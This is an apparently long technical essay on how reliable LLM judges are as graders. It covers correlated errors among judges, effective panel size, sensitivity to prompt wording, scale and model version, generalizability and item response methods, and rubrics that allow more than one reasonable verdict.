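Suppose three graders each give the right verdict on 80% of patches. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of patches and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. If they always err on the same patches, the majority is right on 80%, no better than a single grader.

The graders who always err together agree on every patch, so their raw agreement and kappa are both 1. The independent graders are unanimous on only 52% of patches, but those unanimous verdicts are right 98.5% of the time. Higher agreement can therefore come with less trustworthy verdicts. To find out whether its graders err together or independently, a team needs reference labels that don't come from those graders.

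Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, show how easily agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. They tested 60 versions of an LLM judge (ten models, with different prompts and amounts of reasoning) on 600 answers to hard exam questions and reported an average accuracy of 96.5%. But for 553 of those answers, at least 90% of the versions agreed, and the paper used their majority verdict as the reference label. This guarantees an average accuracy of at least 90% on those 553 answers. Shared errors may well be rare here, since every judge was given the verified answer, but this method would have counted any such error as correct.

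### How many graders is a panel worth?

Most panels fall between the two extremes. The correlation of two graders' errors, r, is 0 if one grader's errors reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if both always err on the same items. A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, converts r into an effective number of graders:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n graders have errors with the same variance, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average error is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times one grader's variance. For m independent graders, it is 1/m times one grader's variance. Setting the two equal gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). Nine graders with r = 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 9 / 5.8, or about 1.6, independent graders.

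| Error correlation | 3 graders | 9 graders | 32 graders | No limit on graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Adding graders can't raise the effective number of independent graders above 1/r, where r is the correlation between graders. At a correlation of 0.4, the limit is 2.5, and nine graders already count as about 2.1.

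The formula assumes that all graders are equally error-prone, that every pair is equally correlated, and that the team gives them equal weight. It also describes an average, so it doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose the three graders from before are each wrong on 20% of patches, and whenever any of them is wrong, exactly two are. The majority is then wrong on 30% of patches, more often than any single grader, although the correlation is only 0.375 and the effective number is 1.7. With the same error rate and correlation, the majority would be wrong on only 14% of patches if the graders all copied one verdict on 37.5% of them and judged the rest independently.

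### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models from seven developers were. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation with the same error rates but independent errors.

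All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right on only 63.1% of pairs. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "wrong" verdict may only mean that the judges differed from most people. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

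Even unrelated graders tend to make errors on the same hard items. To allow for this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. This kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the judges, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The shuffle accounts only for what people find difficult, so pairs that are easy for people but hard for every model still count as shared errors. That seems right, because the panel gets them wrong either way.

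Kohli also estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent graders, and suggests that the problem is specific to language models. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kohli simulated the ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100 available for each item, which leaves out any habits that particular people share.

Using more judges and newer models hasn't removed the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 judges, many of them 2026 models, the same three kinds of sentence task Kohli used. The 32 judges were equivalent to 1.97 to 2.23 independent ones. The formula then gives an average correlation of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's nine. Newer models may make more similar errors, but the larger panel also included up to five models from one developer, which could explain the higher correlation.

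The effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li and colleagues measured how well the 32 judges estimated the share of people who chose each label, and the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people.

Asking one judge several times gives even less independent evidence. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, and of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Their predictions of how accurate a jury of repeated votes would be were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they treated the votes as independent, and by less than one when they allowed for the correlation.

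### Why models err alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random errors. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random errors. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

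Sharing a developer raised the rate by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8 points on the second. Models of similar size also shared more errors. These effects are modest compared with the overall rates, so choosing judges from different companies removes only a small part of the problem. The rate was also higher for pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

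In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and the mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Question difficulty explained little of this, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Overlapping training data could also lead models to make similar mistakes, but outsiders can rarely check because most developers don't publish their data.

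Some of the overlap may come from the questions. People as well as models may choose one wrong option more often than the others. And if the answer key is wrong, every model that answers correctly will appear to make the same mistake, which would affect the most accurate models most.

A judge that would make the same mistake as the model it grades is likely to mark that mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

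### The case for mixed panels

A panel can still be useful. In 2024 Verga and colleagues reported that a panel of small, varied models matched people's judgments better than one large judge did. Summarizing that work, Vaugrante and Hagendorff add that the panel cost less and showed less preference for its own outputs.

Kohli's results are compatible with this. The nine judges were right on 67.5% of the sentence pairs on average, so the majority's 72.0% was 4.5 points higher. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on the other two sets of sentences the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team with reference labels may therefore do better using only its best judge. If a team has no labels to show which judge is best, a panel protects it from picking a poor one.

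Which judges are on a panel matters more than how many there are. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of error diversity by 25 to 56%, even though the judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. The accuracy gains are small, and would probably be smaller on new items, because Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same items.

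Using judges from different developers also helps when comparing those developers' models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured outputs from their own family, so a panel drawn from one family would tilt the result towards that family. Mixing families balances these preferences but doesn't make the judges' errors independent. When Yang and colleagues combined judges from different families, the juries still did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

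Kohli calculates that halving the correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges equivalent to 3.5 independent ones instead of 2.2, but doesn't know whether any mix of current models would achieve this. Graders that use different information may be more likely to make independent errors. For the invoice patch, a test of whether an invoice without an address is held back would probably help more than adding a tenth language model.

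### Agreement on models and agreement on outputs

Judges can agree almost perfectly about which models are better but much less about single outputs. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) score the work of 32 language models on 100 writing tasks, with 11 settings for randomness, for a total of 105,600 gradings. Any two judges' rankings of the models by average score had a correlation of about 0.99. For single outputs by the same model, the correlation between two judges' scores averaged 0.72, and the intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.67.

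Much of the gap comes from averaging, which partly cancels random errors. If two judges' scores for one output typically differ by 1.5 points in a random direction, their averages over 100 outputs typically differ by only 1.5 / √100 = 0.15 points. The models' averages ran from 1.2 to 7.8, so differences of 0.15 would hardly change the ranking. The range of quality also matters, because a correlation is usually lower over a narrower range. Some of the 32 models had not been trained to follow instructions and wrote far worse than the rest, whereas the figure of 0.72 is for outputs by one model, which vary less.

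So the two figures are compatible, and a correlation of 0.99 across all 32 models doesn't establish the order of models with similar scores. The models ranked second to fifth averaged 6.83, 6.72, 6.69 and 6.62, and random differences of 0.15 could easily reorder them.

Averaging also can't cancel a preference that the judges share. If all three like confident, well-formatted prose, a model that writes that way gets higher scores on every task, and the judges agree on its high rank whether or not its content is sound. In an example from Song and colleagues, the judges scored a business plan for a tutoring company in China above 9 out of 10 and praised its presentation. None of them mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to write down what they knew about the subject before scoring, GPT-5.1 gave the plan 3.7 and Claude 6.5, but Gemini still gave it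 9.9.

The plan is one striking case, but the wider evidence that the judges' agreement is shallow is less clear. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation between judges was 0.22 for one model's outputs and 0.25 for another's. Giving the judges the same five headings raised the correlations to 0.54 and 0.70. Song and colleagues conclude that most of the agreement comes from the shared rubric. But judges with different rubrics are partly measuring different things, so we should expect them to agree less. Without human scores for the same outputs, the experiment can't show which set of grades was more accurate.

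Agreement on averages isn't enough when training a model on a judge's scores or deciding whether to accept a single patch, because each score has its own consequences. The problem may be worst for strong models. The scores for outputs from DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest average score, had an ICC of only 0.38.

### Does the verdict change when it should?

A more direct test is to change the property that the judge is meant to measure and see whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* did this for overstatement in scientific claims. It made small edits to claims that the evidence supported. Some edits made the claim go further than the evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or by deleting the word "may". Others changed only the formatting, tone or word order.

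Three people judged whether each edit made a claim go further than the evidence allowed, without knowing which sentence in the pair had been edited. The researchers kept the 246 overreaching edits and 96 harmless ones whose intended effect at least two of the three confirmed. Seven judges then gave graded scores, and the researchers set a cut-off for each judge so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

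On average, the judges correctly kept the same verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, but they changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that overstated the claim. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict for 56.1% of these and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, for 9.3%. All seven did better when the edit made a claim cover more cases (38.3%) than when it made the claim more confident (26.2%). They missed deleted hedges such as "may" most often, changing the verdict for only 21.0%.

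The 31.9% depends partly on the cut-off, since a looser one would catch more real changes but also flag more harmless edits. The 94.5% may be too high, because the harmless edits didn't include padding, which often sways judges. The researchers dropped padding because the three people couldn't agree that it left a claim unchanged. Still, people identified the overreaching edits fairly consistently, agreeing on about 89% of them, so unclear cases don't fully explain the judges' failures.

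Two judges that both overlook a deleted "may" will agree about the sentence before and after the edit, so ordinary agreement figures wouldn't reveal this weakness. Agreement with human labels can also be misleading if something simpler than quality predicts the labels. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* also built predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. They reproduced 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. A judge that matches 85% of such votes is 35 points above chance, but only about 18 points above a predictor that can't understand the content. Matching the votes is therefore weaker evidence of judgment, though the votes weren't necessarily mistaken, since people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers.

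The company could run a small version of the test on its own judge. It would take patches that the maintainer accepts and make two copies of each, one with a variable renamed and one that breaks a house rule. The judge should still approve the first copy but reject the second. The test needs both copies because a judge that approves everything would be right about every renamed copy, and a judge that rejects any altered patch would be right about every copy that breaks a rule.

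## How can a team tell that the measurement is unstable?

A test for instability checks that the verdict stays the same when nothing that matters has changed, unlike the test with two copies of a patch, which changes something that matters and looks for a new verdict. The company can grade the same patches again, swap the order of two patches, reword the prompt, change the scale, or move to another version of the judge. Grading the same patches again should come first, because it shows how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed. If 8% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 9% change after the prompt is reworded, the rewording probably had very little effect.

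### Grading the same items again

A team can regrade a hundred or so patches and count how many verdicts change. Regrading a single patch reveals little, because a judge that approves a borderline patch 70% of the time will still give the same verdict twice in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²).

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight language models grade the same material three times with identical prompts and settings. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha.

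| Judge | Are summaries factually consistent? | Which chatbot answer is better? (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Running up to ten repeats hardly changed the figures. Self-agreement also varied with the criterion. On a third benchmark, DeepSeek and Qwen3 were fairly consistent when scoring summaries for coherence but very inconsistent when scoring them for fluency.

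These alphas are far below the 0.992 that Norman and colleagues found for their most repeatable judge on MT-Bench. The two studies used different models and different sampling settings. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to 0, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier left sampling on, so the model chose at random among likely next words. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of judges that grade essays, sampling accounted for 38 to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge.

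A judge seems to be about as accurate with sampling switched off as in any other single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching it off makes a judge less accurate, but on the summaries accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, which is no more than the usual spread between single runs. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

If many verdicts change on a repeat, the company shouldn't accept or reject a patch based on one run. It should also look at which patches get different verdicts, since these may be the ones the rubric doesn't settle. If hardly any verdicts change, the company has learned only that sampling noise is small. At temperature 0, a borderline verdict looks as stable as any other, although a trivial change to the prompt might reverse it.

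### Swapping the order

When a judge compares two patches, the company can show each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias should change its preference no more often than it does when the same order is repeated. If nearly all the extra changes favour whichever patch came first, the cause is position bias, while changes in both directions look more like noise.

Accuracy figures can miss a judge's bias toward answers in one position. As Stanford AIMS Lab points out, if the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a preference for first place helps as often as it hurts. But if a team always shows the same system in the favoured position, a judge as biased as Qwen 3 8B could rate it well above an equally good rival. Showing the pairs in random order turns the bias into noise, which averages out over many items. Judging each pair in both orders cancels the bias more directly,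 and the team can record a tie when the two verdicts conflict.

### Rewording the prompt

A team that deploys a judge settles on one wording of the judge's instructions, and any peculiarity of that wording affects every verdict. Repeating the grading with the same wording can't detect this. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes a pilot in which a judge graded 20 answers twice and gave identical scores. Its reliability across repeats was therefore 1, the maximum, as it would be for any judge that repeated its scores exactly, however bad those scores were.

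Zhu proposes grading the same answers under several wordings and measuring how much of the variation in scores comes from the wording. In a simulation of a judge that never varied under a given wording, this method gave an average reliability of 0.865, whereas repeated grading with the same wording would have given 1. Estimates from single studies with 210 answers and three wordings were imprecise, with nine out of ten falling between 0.67 and 0.99. More answers would not help much, because three wordings are a very small sample of those the team could have chosen.

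The essay audit tried one independently written version of each rubric. In Portuguese, the order of the judges from lenient to severe hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In English the correlation was 0.56, so about 12 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped order. A team that has measured a judge's severity should measure it again after editing the prompt.

If a verdict changes after rewording, either the judge is reacting to details that should not matter, or the two wordings ask for different things. Someone who knows the task should read both versions before the team attributes the change to the judge.

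### The same rule, alone and among 57

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, Princeton, November 2026) tested whether the text around a rule affects judges' verdicts when the rule's wording stays the same. The researchers simplified the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, into 57 rules. Six judges then checked 500 exchanges between users and AI systems, once with each rule in a separate prompt and once with all 57 rules together. The researchers repeated every check five times.

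In one exchange, a user asks whether melatonin is a safe sleep aid for a ten-year-old. The AI replies that it is generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, acting as the judge, decided that the reply broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violations when it saw all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, 65 to 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were for rules about style, such as being concise. But all six judges also became less likely to find violations of a rule that matters for safety, which forbids a model from pursuing objectives it wasn't given.

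Liao and colleagues also counted how often the verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts. The rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Part of this rise would occur even if context had no effect, because a single mistaken "violation" among the separate checks is enough to create a contradiction. If a judge wrongly flags an acceptable reply in 1% of checks, independently, the chance of at least one false flag is 2% with two checks and 44% with 57. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that judges become more lenient.

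It is harder to say which verdict is right, because the study has no correct answers to compare with and lawyers often read one provision in light of the others. Liao and colleagues describe a case in which a slightly drunk user asks whether to take the wheel from a much drunker friend, and the AI says yes. GPT-OSS-120B, another of the judges, classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when it was given only the rule on that, but as safe behaviour when it was given the full set of rules. A thoughtful person could defend either verdict, but the choice between them depended on the layout of the prompt, which nobody had intended to affect it.

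Requiring a written verdict on every rule before the overall one reduced the contradictions for three judges and increased them for two. Retraining a judge to be consistent helped, as did rewriting the rules to state how they relate to each other. As a simple precaution, the company can check the address rule both by itself and within the full list of house rules. If the verdicts differ, the company has to decide which reading it wants, and should use the same layout for every agent it compares.

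### Changing the scale

If a judge's scoring is stable, an answer that gets 4 out of 5 should get about 80 out of 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this with six judges that scored the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. The researchers converted all the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation between each judge's three sets of scores. The correlation averaged 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxic language, but only 0.74 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.48 for Mistral 7B to 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B.

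The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement on MT-Bench is probably noise. Repeating the grading on the same scale would have shown how much. However much of it is noise, a score of 4 out of 5 in one report is not interchangeable with 80 out of 100 in another on open-ended tasks, even if the same model gave both scores.

### Changing the version of the judge

Most teams use a judge through its developer's online service, and the developer can update or withdraw the judge. The essay audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same 977 Portuguese essays, which people had scored from 0 to 1,000.

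| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would produce. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet family, so a team can't predict the next change from the last. The provider withdrew Sonnet 4 from the auditor's account partway through the study, before the model had graded any of the English essays.

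Suppose the company grades agent A in spring and agent B in autumn, and the judge changes in between. The difference in scores then reflects both the difference between the agents and the change in the judge. To compare the agents, the company has to grade A's old patches again with the new version of the judge, which is possible only if it kept the patches.

A small fixed set of outputs is enough to detect most changes. In the audit, grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays because the change in score varied widely from essay to essay. Even for the pair of versions where it varied least, the standard deviation was 47 points, which gives the average over 20 essays a standard error of about 10.5 points and the average over 100 essays a standard error of 4.7.

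### What severity affects

The audit covered 2,377 essays in two languages, with hypotheses and analyses fixed before data collection. Each of the 12 judges scored the essays three times. The most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on the Portuguese essays, yet all 12 had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose a judge by its correlation could therefore end up with either a lenient or a severe one.

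Severity matters most at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays failed on Nova Lite's scores but would have passed on the human scores. Correcting Nova Lite's scores using 100 human-graded essays cut these wrongful failures to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still on the wrong side of the mark, because correcting for severity does not remove the judge's mistakes on individual essays.

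The audit also tested whether severity distorts which judge appears to agree best with people. It ranked the judges by the weighted kappa between their scores and the human scores, then ranked them again after correcting for severity. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order, but chance could explain every reversal. The largest was 0.029, and the test could only have detected reversals above about 0.11, so smaller real reversals remain possible. This result doesn't show whether severity can change the order of essays or AI systems.

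A judge that is equally severe with every AI system doesn't change the systems' ranking, but if different judges grade different systems, the ranking may reflect little except which judge graded which system. Severity can also vary with quality. On two of the four sets of English essays, the judges were harder on strong essays than on weak ones, which narrows the gap between their scores. On another set the pattern was reversed, so no single correction would work for every set.

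### Splitting the variance

The tests so far deal with one source of instability at a time. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, compares several sources together. It treats the items and graders in an evaluation as samples from all those a team might have used, and estimates how much each contributes to the variance of the scores.

Suppose several agents all attempt the same bugs, and every grader scores every patch. The variance for ranking the agents has four relevant parts:

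- S, the variance between systems, which the company wants to measure.
- SI, the system-by-item variance, which arises because one agent does better on some bugs and another does better on others.
- SG, the system-by-grader variance, which arises because graders favour different agents. This is the grader-by-system interaction.
- R, the residual, which combines random noise with any effect specific to one grader's view of one agent's patch for one bug.

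Differences in bug difficulty and grader severity don't appear here because they affect all the agents equally. The company would have to include them if it cared about the level of a score, for example to compare it with a pass mark.

The coefficient G is the share of the variance in the agents' average scores that comes from the agents themselves. With n_i items and n_g graders,

G = S / (S + SI/n_i + SG/n_g + R/(n_i × n_g))

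The calculation divides each source of error by the number of times the evaluation takes a new sample of it. In this example, S = 1, SI = 5, SG = 0.30 and R = 20.

| Items | Graders | SI/n_i | SG/n_g | R/(n_i × n_g) | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.82 |

Grading ten times as many items raises G from 0.65 to 0.75. Adding two graders instead raises it to 0.82, with less than a third as many gradings. Adding items does not reduce the system-by-grader variance, so it limits G even though it is much smaller than the residual of 20. If the only grader favors agent A's style, all of A's patches score higher, and averaging over more patches does not remove the bias. With one grader, G can therefore never exceed 1/1.30, or 0.77.

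The company can also use the formula to plan how many items and graders it needs. To reach a G of 0.90, it would need about 1,050 items with three graders, or about 177 with five. The second plan needs 885 gradings instead of 3,150.

The estimates depend on the design of the trial. If a trial has only one grader, that grader's preferences look like real differences between the agents, and the company will overestimate S. Preferences that all the graders share have the same effect, so adding graders that make similar mistakes helps less than the formula predicts. If each grader scores each patch only once, the company can't tell how much of R is noise that wouldn't recur if the same grader scored the patch again. It would have to grade some patches twice to find out. Likewise, if an agent writes only one patch per bug, SI includes the luck of that attempt.

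The essay audit provides real variances for the Portuguese essays, with essays in place of systems. Differences between essays made up 60% of the total variance, judges' severity 17%, judges' differing views of particular essays 15%, and variation between runs 8%. For ranking the essays, one run of one judge gives a G of 0.72. Three runs of that judge raise it to 0.77, because repeated runs reduce only the variation between runs, which is the smallest part. One run each of three judges takes the same number of gradings and raises G to 0.89.

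### What item response models add

An average treats a score of 4 as the same evidence whoever gave it. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the quality of each output and the habits of each grader together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply one called the graded response model to LLM judges. The probability that an output receives a score of at least k is

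P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the quality of the output. The threshold b_k is the quality at which the judge has an even chance of giving k or more, and a is how sharply the scores respond to quality. If θ is 1, a is 2 and the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the output gets a 4 or better with probability 0.73. If a new wording of the prompt moves the threshold to 1.5, the probability falls to 0.27, though the output's quality has not changed. The model can also show that a judge is strict only at the top of its scale, which a single figure for severity would not show.

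Choi and colleagues tested seven models at temperature 0 with small changes to the prompts (typing errors, extra line breaks and a few synonyms). Their analysis gave each wording its own thresholds and sharpness but kept the quality of each output the same across wordings. To measure consistency, they calculated how much estimated quality varied among outputs that received the same score, then compared this figure across wordings. They accepted differences of up to about 10%, and no model met this standard on every criterion. The differences were usually below 30% for text but ranged from 16% to 132% for judges of images.

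Longer instructions did not reliably reduce the difference. For GPT-4o's scores on how natural a dialogue sounded, it fell from 28% to 10% with a more detailed prompt, and to 1% when the model also reasoned step by step. For GPT-4o mini, the same changes raised it from 11% to 21% and then 47%. If a new wording added one point to every score, the measure would largely miss the change, because the same outputs would still be grouped together.

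These models can also show where an evaluation is precise. In the simplest version, a pass-or-fail task contributes information equal to P(1 − P), where P is an agent's chance of passing. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the reliability at a given ability as 1 − 1/(I × V), where I is the total information and V is the variance in ability between agents. With 100 equally difficult tasks and V = 1, reliability is 0.96 for agents that pass half of the tasks, 0.79 for those that pass 95%, and about zero for those that pass 99%. An evaluation can therefore have high overall reliability and still be useless for choosing between the two best agents.

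When every grader has scored every output, simpler methods may work as well as an item response model. In the essay audit, plain averages put the judges in the same order of severity as the model did. The model is more useful when different graders have scored different outputs, because an average then mixes the quality of the outputs with the severity of the graders who scored them.

### When a reliability coefficient describes the wrong thing

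Teams sometimes calculate a reliability coefficient from one judge's verdicts on a checklist, because this needs neither repeats nor reference labels. A common choice is KR-20, the Kuder-Richardson coefficient. For a checklist of K lines,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

where p is the share of answers that satisfy a given line, the sum runs over all the lines, and s² is the variance of the total scores. It is high when answers that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others. Nothing in the formula refers to the judge.

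Zhu shows that a low KR-20 can make a good judge look poor. He constructed answers to science questions from known claims, so the correct verdict on every line of a ten-line checklist was certain. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 4.7% of the lines. KR-20 was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have had almost the same KR-20.

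The near-equality is partly a coincidence, since the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the coefficient. The simulations are stronger evidence. With the error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. It was also almost the same for a judge that was wrong 10% of the time as for one that was wrong 20% of the time but graded a more varied set of answers.

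Other borrowed statistics have similar problems. One that looks like the chance of a correct pass-or-fail decision was 0.60 for a pass mark of five lines, although 93% of the judge's decisions were correct. It was even lower, at 0.54, for the error-free verdicts. The false-approval and false-rejection rates were far more useful. The judge accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. But calculating these rates requires reference labels. Zhu argues that a team without them has to vary the wording or the grader to learn anything about the judge itself.

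Item response models have the same problem. Choi and colleagues treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge, but Zhu objects that their coefficient also depends on how varied the outputs are. The results Choi and colleagues report support this objection. All seven models, from four developers, had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether a dialogue was understandable. It is more likely that nearly all the dialogues were understandable, leaving little to tell apart, than that all seven models were incapable of recognising an understandable dialogue.

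G has the same weakness. In the example with 100 items and one grader, suppose the company compares only agents of similar quality, so that S is 0.25 instead of 1. G falls from 0.65 to 0.31, although the grader and the items are no worse. The company should therefore report the variances along with G, so that readers can tell whether a low G comes from the grading or from agents that hardly differ.

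## When does the rubric allow more than one reasonable verdict?

Some disagreements remain even when every grader is consistent. One maintainer may always accept the invoice patch and another always reject it, because the company's one-line rubric allows both verdicts.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the rubric allows more than one reasonable verdict on an item. This depends on the item as well as the rubric. The same loose wording may allow only one reasonable verdict on 95 patches and more than one on five others.

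*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) distinguishes ambiguous instructions, which lack context that graders need, from vague ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept. The company's rubric has both problems. It doesn't tell graders whether the address rule is part of the reported problem, though the company could fix that by adding a sentence. It also leaves "acceptable" undefined, and graders may still disagree about borderline cases under any definition the company writes.

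### What a forced choice hides

Most rubrics require graders to choose exactly one verdict, which is called forced choice. The alternative is a response set, in which a grader lists every verdict that could reasonably apply. With two possible verdicts, the response set can be "accept" alone, "reject" alone, or both.

Guerdan and colleagues model how a group of graders arrives at its forced-choice verdicts on one item. Graders interpret the rubric differently, so they start with different response sets. Lapses of attention change some of those sets. Graders who find both verdicts reasonable then have to pick one. In symbols,

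O = F E θ

where θ is the share of graders who would have each response set after a careful reading, E holds the probabilities that a lapse turns one set into another, F holds the probabilities of picking each verdict from a given set, and O is the share of graders who end up giving each verdict.

Suppose 100 maintainers consider the invoice patch. After a careful reading, 20 would find only "accept" reasonable, 40 only "reject", and 40 both. If one in ten of those with a single verdict misreads the patch and takes the opposite view, 22 find only "accept" reasonable and 38 only "reject". If three-quarters of the 40 who find both reasonable reject the patch, they add 10 acceptances and 30 rejections. The final count is 32 acceptances and 68 rejections, although 60 of the 100 would have called accepting the patch reasonable after a careful reading.

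Forcing graders to pick one verdict can create disagreement where there was none. Suppose a customer asks a support agent how to reset a device, and the agent replies, "See page 12 of the manual." Asked whether this is rude, every person and the LLM judge find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. When they have to choose, people pick "no" 80% of the time and the judge picks "yes" 80% of the time. A person and the judge then both pick "no" in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases and both pick "yes" in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so they agree only 32% of the time, even though they consider the same answers reasonable.

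Suppose a second judge treats only "no" as reasonable. It agrees with people on 80% of verdicts, so a team that selects judges by agreement would prefer it, even though its interpretation of the reply is the one that differs from theirs. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because kappa would be 0 for both judges if every item were like this one.

Comparing response sets ranks the two judges correctly. For each possible verdict, Guerdan and colleagues take the difference between the share of people who include it and the share of the judge's runs that include it. They then square these differences and add them up. Here everyone includes both verdicts. The first judge does too, so its error is 0. The second judge never includes "yes", so its error is 1.

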